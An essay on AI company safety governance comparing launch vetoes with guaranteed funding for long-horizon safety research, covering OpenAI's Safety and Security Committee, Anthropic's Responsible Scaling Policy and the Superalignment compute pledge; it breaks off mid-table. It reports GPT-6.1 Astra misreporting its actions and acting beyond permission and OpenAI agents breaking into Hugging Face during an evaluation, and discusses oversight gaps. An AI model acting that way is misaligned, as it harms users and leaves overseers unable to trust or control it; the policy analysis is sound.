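# Launch vetoes and guaranteed funding for long-horizon AI safety research

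## Two ways to protect safety inside an AI company

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can bind themselves with two kinds of safety commitment. A launch veto gives a person or committee the authority to delay or block a model's release until the company has met stated concerns. A research guarantee reserves people, money or computing power for a line of research, regardless of what the company's current products need. The guarantee has to supply these resources for years, whereas a veto concerns a single event.

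The difference matters most for slow research. Some problems in AI safety may take several generations of models to solve, and no product on this year's schedule depends on solving them. A company can adopt a launch veto without committing anything to that research. Whether the veto still helps the research indirectly depends on how the company allocates its scarce resources.

### What a frontier developer is short of

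A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a more precise threshold. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and it puts those with annual revenues above $500 million in a separate category. The leading group is small. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, covers five companies or divisions, namely OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It estimates, with wide margins of error, that each had access to the equivalent of roughly 0.6 million to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

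Such chips supply compute, the processing capacity that a company needs to train, run and study AI models. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but the shortage persisted. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the allocation of chips inside the company "pain and suffering". Researchers at Nvidia, which designs the chips, also told their manager that they wanted more, and the chief executive answered that Nvidia had already sold them.

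Growth on that scale does not end the shortage because both main uses of compute, running finished models for customers (inference) and research and development, grow with it. Epoch AI estimates, from figures OpenAI showed investors before the end of 2024, that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion that year on compute for inference and $5 billion on compute for research and development. By 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI argues that research takes so much compute because a company at the frontier has many plausible directions and must run expensive experiments to find out which ideas work. The final training runs behind released models are a small share of the spending.

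*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a simple economic model of this. In the model, a developer divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Extra compute for safety therefore means less service for customers or slower capability research.

Skilled people are scarce as well, partly because many of the engineers who can make a model safer can also make it stronger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports, for example, that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in the autumn of 2026, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. New companies compete for the same people. *What are AI neolabs and why are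 they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups in two years, with $23 billion in funding between them. Some of these put research ahead of quick commercial returns, which hints that their founders could not do so elsewhere.

### Why product deadlines compete with research

Product teams usually have the stronger claim on scarce resources. OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel in which better models bring more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the compute behind the next generation. A late launch therefore reduces the company's sales now and its compute later. A three-month delay to a research project with no customer does not appear as a loss in anyone's accounts.

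The most detailed recent description of the competition is a Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too little compute to validate their research. One former employee described a "cut-throat race" among companies to have the best model every quarter.

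OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounts for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product. Both accounts may be accurate. Chen linked the long-term roadmap to an automated researcher, which is a capability goal, and neither he nor his critics gave a figure for safety research. Product deadlines also do not explain every refusal. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left after leadership turned down his requests for staff and compute, but he also had a scientific disagreement with the chief scientist, who thought the existing approach was more promising than Tworek's.

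Deadlines put pressure on both safety checks and model development. Fortune (2024) reported friction at OpenAI between the teams that assessed products for undue risk and the commercial teams that wanted to release them. Many employees thought o1, a model released that year, was not ready, but chief executive Sam Altman pushed to launch it anyway. Epoch AI suspects that market pressure also kept OpenAI from spending more time and compute on training GPT-5, its main model of 2025. If even a flagship model cannot get extra months, a research project that promises results in five years is poorly placed to compete for resources.

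### Two kinds of safety work

Safety work inside these companies varies in how closely it depends on a launch. Release-driven safety work is the testing, safeguards and monitoring a company needs to get a particular model approved.

To block questions about weapons in the next model, engineers train a small separate model, called a classifier, to read what users ask and what the large model answers, and to stop the exchange when it turns to, say, producing a nerve agent. They can measure how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless chemistry questions the classifier blocks by mistake. They have a deadline, and the product team is their ally because it cannot launch without them. The work can still require a lot of compute. OpenAI put the compute needed for one new monitoring system at about 20 percent of that used by whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI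 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Long-horizon safety research is work that no current release depends on and that researchers expect to produce results only after several model generations. An example is a theory of how to check systems that outperform their checkers. Developers now correct models partly by having people judge the output, which works while the judges can tell good output from bad. Once a system writes a proof or a large program that no reviewer can follow, a reviewer may approve it because it looks right, and training on such approvals teaches the system to produce answers that look right. A useful theory would specify when a weaker judge, perhaps helped by other AI systems, can still tell a sound answer from a convincing wrong one. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take to develop such a theory or whether the first few attempts will produce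 anything useful.

The subject of safety work does not determine whether it serves a planned release or is long-horizon research. In alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, engineers may repair a specific fault in a model before its release or study why such faults arise at all. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards as the areas to which Anthropic reassigned staff. Counting the staff in those areas would not show how many work on questions that no planned model depends on.

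Published breakdowns of compute use have the same weakness. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute. Their illustrative breakdown includes 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 4 percent for research with minimal effect on capabilities. Even with real figures, the last category could combine work on the next release with work on problems ten years away.

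### The two instruments compared

How much a launch veto covers depends partly on what counts as a launch and who holds the veto. The SB 53 bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). A veto with that scope leaves the company free to train the model and use it internally. Management can already choose to delay a launch, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it held its Claude Mythos model back from release over cybersecurity risks, so a veto adds protection when someone else can stop a launch that management wants. At OpenAI, a board committee can delay releases, and at Anthropic, a designated officer is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy.

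A research guarantee needs an amount, a period and a rule against taking the resources back. Without that rule it is an ordinary budget, which managers can cut when a product needs the chips. It also matters whether the amount is a fixed number or a share of the total. If OpenAI had reserved a tenth of its chips for a project at the end of 2023 as a fixed number, those chips would have made up about 0.6 percent of its total two years later, after 17-fold growth. A reserve defined as a share would still have been a tenth. The best-known attempt at a guarantee is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the research team never received it.

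| | Launch veto | Research guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | An event: the release of a model | A flow of people, money or compute |
| When it acts | Before a launch, if the holder objects | Throughout the period, at every budget round |
| Whom it binds | Executives and product teams who want to launch | Executives who allocate staff and compute |
| How a breach shows | The model goes on sale despite an objection | Posts stay empty and compute requests fail, usually out of public view |
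| What it cannot do | Create research | Stop a product |

A broken funding guarantee is much harder to detect than an overridden veto. Anyone can see that a model is on sale, although outsiders may not learn that somebody objected. To see where compute went, an outsider needs the company's records. Dean and Larsen propose a scheme that shows how much work this could involve. The company would log every computing job with its owner, chip type and running time, sort the jobs by purpose, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an independent auditor check them. They concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. A company could exploit that to meet the guarantee only on paper, by relabelling work it would have done anyway as safety research.

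### Four invented companies

Four hypothetical frontier developers, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, differ only in their commitments. Each plans to launch a model next month, but its testers have just found that the model sometimes gives usable help with a chemical weapon, and that a reliable filter would take 30 engineers ten weeks to build. Each also employs 20 researchers on a five-year programme on how to check AI systems that outperform their checkers. A rival is about to launch its own model.

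Elm has neither a launch veto nor guaranteed funding. Its executives may postpone the launch, since a disaster would hurt them too, but nothing obliges them to, and they may instead ship now and add the filter later. The research programme must pass a budget review every quarter for five years, 20 reviews in all. Even with a 95 percent chance of passing each one, its chance of lasting the full five years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, if the reviews are independent.

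Cedar has a research guarantee but no launch veto. The guarantee lets its 20 researchers keep their posts and compute through all 20 reviews, so they have time to investigate, though they may find nothing. Without a veto, they can warn the executives about the chemical-weapons result but can't stop them from releasing the model on schedule.

Ash has both protections. The holder of the veto blocks the launch until the filter works, and the guarantee prevents management from borrowing the 20 researchers to build it, so the engineers must come from product or capability teams. This is the safest of the four arrangements and the most expensive, because the company loses ten weeks of sales and cannot shorten the delay by drawing on the programme. Its executives will therefore have the strongest reasons to reinterpret both promises.

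Birch has only a launch veto. The veto delays the model, as it does at Ash, but doesn't determine what happens to the research programme. The company has to find 30 engineers quickly. It could take them from the product teams, or it could take the 20 researchers, who know a great deal about how models misbehave, and either return them after the launch or keep them for the next filter. But the delay might also give the programme ten weeks in which the frontier moves a little more slowly, and executives who have just lost a launch date might hire more safety staff to avoid another delay.

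The relevant comparison for long-horizon safety research is therefore between Birch and Elm. If the research programme lasts longer or produces more knowledge at Birch, a launch veto provides part of what a research guarantee would. If the programme does worse at Birch, the veto harms the research it seems to protect. If the two programmes do equally well, anyone who wants the research has to secure it separately.

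## How a launch veto works and who holds one

Birch could block its launch because someone there had the chemical-weapons result in writing and the authority to act on it. Real companies divide the work behind such a decision among testers, executives and directors, and a veto's effectiveness depends on who does each part.

### From trigger to release

A release decision starts with a trigger, an event that obliges the company to test a model. The trigger can be a planned launch, a date or a jump in capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, describes two triggers in its change log. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute reflects both the amount of computation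 used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both produces a fourfold rise.

Testers then run evaluations, which measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave. They have to try as hard as someone determined to misuse the model would. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question in one attempt out of five. A tester who asks once will usually see it fail, but someone who asks ten times and keeps the best answer has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting a usable one, if the attempts are independent. Anthropic (2026) has admitted that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques like this, though it judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

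Next, staff turn the results into a written risk assessment. Anthropic's Risk Report covers the evidence about its models, their safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The holder of a veto usually relies on such documents and briefings rather than on the model itself.

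A veto holder can decide under an approval rule, where the model ships only after the holder agrees, or an objection rule, where it ships unless the holder acts. The difference matters when the holder is busy or poorly informed, because failing to respond blocks the launch under an approval rule but allows it under an objection rule.

A delay also needs conditions for ending it. At Birch, the holder might demand that the filter stop 99 of every 100 test requests for weapons help while blocking no more than one harmless chemistry question in a thousand. The engineers build the filter, the testers repeat the evaluations, preferably with requests the engineers haven't seen, and the holder lifts the block if the results meet the conditions. Without stated conditions, the delay becomes a negotiation in which the product team argues every week that the model is now fit to sell.

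### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a launch, but at first it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Chief executive Sam Altman was a member, as were the chief scientist and the heads of security, alignment and preparedness, whose own work fell within the review.

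Four months later the SSC gained the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee. The SSC was to oversee launches "along with the full board", however, which left unclear whether it could delay a release alone.

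OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order a halt to a model's release without having to ask management for one. It has this power under commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in October 2025. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Both states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to object. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the SSC "require mitigation measures", up to and including a halt to a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the same power among the commitments Delaware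 obtained.

Other clauses of the California agreement protect the committee's independence. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, which can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The SSC's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone, which gives the SSC a firmer legal footing than a voluntary policy would.

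The corporation must also sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. This sounds like an approval rule, under which a launch would wait for the committee's consent, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions either. The agreement names no test result that would oblige the committee to halt a model.

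Kolter has described the power more mildly than the agreement does. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later, in May 2026, he testified at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

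The testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the court transcript, is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. The two formal requests are also some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. When the states announced their agreements, a critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no such evidence. Kolter's quoted answers don't include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management may have complied because the SSC could order a halt, or because the delays did the company little harm.

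The committee's membership also partly supports the critic's view. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also serves on the corporation's board, so the other committee members oversee a business they help direct. Under the agreement, OpenAI must name at least one more nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. It had not done so by September.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

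At Anthropic, the decision normally rests with management. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 8 July 2026, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that helps oversee the policy.

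The RSO has six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including "the allocation of sufficient resources";
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
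- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

These decisions need the RSO's approval, so the officer holds a kind of launch veto. It is weaker than the SSC's in one respect, because the RSO works for the company whose launches are in question. The procedure also has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive.

The duty to oversee resources only slightly resembles a research guarantee, because "sufficient" means sufficient to implement the policy, which consists largely of evaluations, safeguards and reports. The clause does not reserve a set amount or guarantee resources for a set period. A research programme like Birch's would benefit only if the RSO judged that the policy could not work without that research.

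Anthropic requires explicit approval from both the board and the LTBT in one case, when marginal risk plays a major role in the argument for going ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic requires the approval because the argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. If four companies each have a model that helps with the same weapon, each can point to the other three, and all four models go on sale. The procedure doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. The RSO interprets the policy, so that judgement may fall to one of the two people whose decision the extra approval is supposed to check.

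In February 2026, with version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic dropped its general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has reached twice its usual pace, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research.

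| Situation | What Anthropic has promised | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
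| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments don't cover the situation that people worried about a race fear most, in which a careless rival is close behind. They also don't cover Birch's problem, because a model that helps an amateur make a chemical weapon may be far from able to replace a research staff, in which case neither duty to delay would apply. Anthropic does plan to keep its protections against that danger, including classifiers, at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. Launching a model without them would depart from the plan, but no clause requires the company to wait.

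Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when it chooses. In August it published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which had just slowed its own work over the risks of an upcoming model. The two companies' rules also differ. OpenAI has given a committee wide power to stop a release but has published no rule for when to use it. Anthropic has written down when it must delay, but the conditions are unusual and its own executives mostly judge whether they apply.

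### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

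Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on measures of alignment than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services where this might have been unsafe. Dishonesty and acting without permission make each other worse. If an agent asked to repair a program also alters a database without permission, and reports only the repair, the user won't know from the report that there is damage to undo.

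In other respects GPT-6.1 Astra was the better product. It could finish more demanding tasks without human help, and it showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. The persistence that helps a model finish a hard task can also lead it to exceed its limits.

Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the planned release. According to Reporter.gr, the company planned to focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. That suggests OpenAI will replace GPT-6.1 Astra rather than fix it.

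Neither CBS News nor Beaumont mentions the SSC, and Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral". This suggests that management made the decision, as with Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Claude Mythos. The committee may have influenced it, since executives who expect an objection have a reason to act first, but no public evidence shows that it did. The case is therefore evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but not that the SSC can stop a launch they want.

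Outside researchers welcomed the decision but disliked its basis. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause, and he wanted researchers to investigate the mechanisms behind the behaviour. A veto holder who requires only better test scores could therefore allow a launch before anyone understands the fault.

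### Where vetoes break

A veto holder depends on information from the people under review. Company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee had four members in November 2025, all part-time directors, while about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Hayden Field's trial coverage, reposted by Techyes. Those 200 work for the company, and management can reorganise them, as it did in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

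The committee would benefit from its own staff. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire people. Ten months later Calvin co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The report calls on OpenAI to disclose what money, staff and access to its technology the committee receives.

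The SSC has one way to get information, which is to delay its review until the data arrive. Kolter's testimony suggests this works when the committee knows what is missing. A delay can't help with facts the company hasn't noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, so even a candid briefing during that week would have left the attack out.

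Anthropic's policy provides for external review, but the review may finish after the company has made its decision. The company must commission a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for an outside researcher to judge the risk. The LTBT can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

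A launch veto is harder to apply to training and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so there was no launch to block. On paper, the SSC oversees safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them, and it can require measures short of a halt. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents. Anthropic's RSP requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those it has already analysed publicly. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before that analysis is published.

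A partner can also launch a model before the company's reviewers have finished. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in the Musk case that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (summarised in NeuronFeed's *musk lawsuit puts openai safety practices under legal scrutiny*). She did not think that model was very dangerous. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported her concern that the company needed reliable processes as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic's rule that the RSO reviews deployment partnerships addresses this gap if the review comes before the partner's launch.

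Secrecy makes all of these failures hard to detect. For 20 months after the SSC gained its power, outsiders could not tell whether it had ever delayed anything, and they learned of the two formal requests only because Musk's case went to trial. The board resolution that defines the committee's authority is still unpublished. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, since a risk assessment can contain instructions for misuse or details of how a model works. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and discloses that each redaction exists. It has also narrowed access to the full text inside the company. It used to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has had to share them with at least 200 employees.

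The company can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. The version of 29 April 2026, for instance, let the LTBT request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Under the policy's terms, the board could therefore abolish the LTBT's right to approve marginal-risk arguments even if the LTBT objected.

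OpenAI would find it harder to weaken the SSC, because it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The attorney general's consent is not required, but the attorney general could take a dispute to court. The Preparedness Framework has no such protection. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite committing to review it at least once a year. The framework specified no safeguards for models at the highest, "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cyberattacks without having added them, and the campaign argues that OpenAI improvised the model's protections. The company had said in August 2026 that it would update the framework. Until it does, the SSC must judge whether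 a critical model's safeguards are adequate without a written standard.

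## How a research guarantee works and how one failed

The SSC can stop a launch without a detailed rulebook because its members have to object only once, at a moment everyone can see coming. A research guarantee has no such moment, and managers can weaken it through many small decisions about chips and staff positions, none of which looks like a breach. Its protection therefore depends heavily on how precisely the company words it.

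### What a guarantee has to specify

Suppose Cedar, the invented company that has a research guarantee but no launch veto, puts its promise in writing. For five years from 1 January, it will reserve 20 research posts and 8 percent of its compute each quarter for research on how to check AI systems that outperform their checkers. The head of the programme will decide which experiments to run. Every quarter, an outside auditor will compare the company's computing records with the promise and publish the result. If the programme received less compute than promised, Cedar must provide the missing compute plus another 50 percent of that amount in the following quarter.

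Each clause blocks a way the company could keep its promise on paper but leave the research short of resources. A company that promises a share of its chips, for instance, could hand over the oldest ones. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 8 percent of the chips has only about 2.8 percent of the compute. Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme addresses this by converting all chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. It also counts idle compute separately, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use. Cedar would need a rule for idle compute too, because 8 percent of the chips in use is less than 8 percent of the chips it has.

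Cedar's guarantee lasts five years, the same length as the programme. If the guarantee came up for renewal every year, researchers would have little reason to begin a three-year experiment.

The head of the programme needs day-to-day control over its computing, which is easy to overlook. If an executive had to approve every large job, Cedar could keep the 8 percent in its annual plan and refuse the requests one at a time. The programme also needs an auditor, because otherwise only the researchers would know about a shortfall, and their contracts might forbid them to talk about it. The penalty gives managers a reason not to underfund the programme in a busy quarter.

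The clause describing the work is the hardest to write. "Research on checking AI systems that outperform their checkers" is fairly narrow, but a company that promised to fund "safety" could keep the promise with almost any work on a model's reliability.

### OpenAI's pledge of July 2023

OpenAI's pledge had few of these clauses. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years.

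Their plan depended on compute. Since people could not reliably judge the output of much smarter models, Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. They would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate the results. They would search automatically for faults in its behaviour and internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. OpenAI presented this as an addition to its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the team's research was long-horizon by design.

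OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised research on aligning superintelligence "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The two time phrases in the longer version are easy to conflate. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and reported a pledge of 20 percent of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years". Leike also omitted "to date" when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

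| Part of a guarantee | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, with no reserved number of posts |
| Amount | 20 percent of the compute "secured to date", with no figure for that total and no definition of "secured" |
| Period | "The next four years", with no schedule |
| Work | Superintelligence alignment, by the new team and others |
| Day-to-day allocation | Nothing |
| Checking | Nothing |
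| Consequence of a breach | Nothing |

"Secured" could mean chips that OpenAI was already using or chips it had under contract for later delivery, which might be a much larger number. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so it could also have counted compute that other teams used. A shortfall at Superalignment therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. To check, an outsider would need a list of everything OpenAI counted towards the 20 percent, which OpenAI never promised to publish.

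### What the team received

Kahn (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team drew its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra processors for new projects. Leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute never came close to 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's questions.

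Every other team at OpenAI went through the same process. The pledge apparently gave Superalignment no priority in it, and the team had no agreed number to appeal to. One source said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20 percent.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system that outperforms them. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

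Five sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never went back to work at the company. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team depended on a powerful ally, which a written right to compute would have made less necessary.

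Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation within days. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had numbered about 25 people, and reassigned the remaining members in May, the same month it founded the SSC.

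Kahn's sources were anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back from former employees who criticised it. People who have left a company in anger may exaggerate, but the sources' account of the shortage matches what Leike said under his own name. The sources agreed that the shortage existed, though they disagreed about when it began.

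In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on internal memos (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). According to a summary by Tech Brew, the magazine reported that Superalignment had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, and on the oldest hardware. If that figure refers to chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller, since older chips are slower.

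OpenAI has answered these accounts only in general terms. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Leike's posts, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories of how to make future models safe. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, a company representative replied, "That’s not, like, a thing." None of these answers addresses how much compute the team received.

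### How much 20 percent could mean

Kahn's source gave three possible readings of the pledge. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. The readings differ because compute can be measured as the number of chips a team holds or as the total work those chips do over time. A team that holds 20 chips for four years gets 80 chip-years of computing, while a budget of 20 chip-years spread evenly over the same period provides only five chips at a time.

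The gap widens as a company's computing capacity grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity in the first year and triples it every year. The rows below show the share of each year's capacity that the team would receive under four readings. Under the third reading, the team gets one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
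|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company's capacity, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
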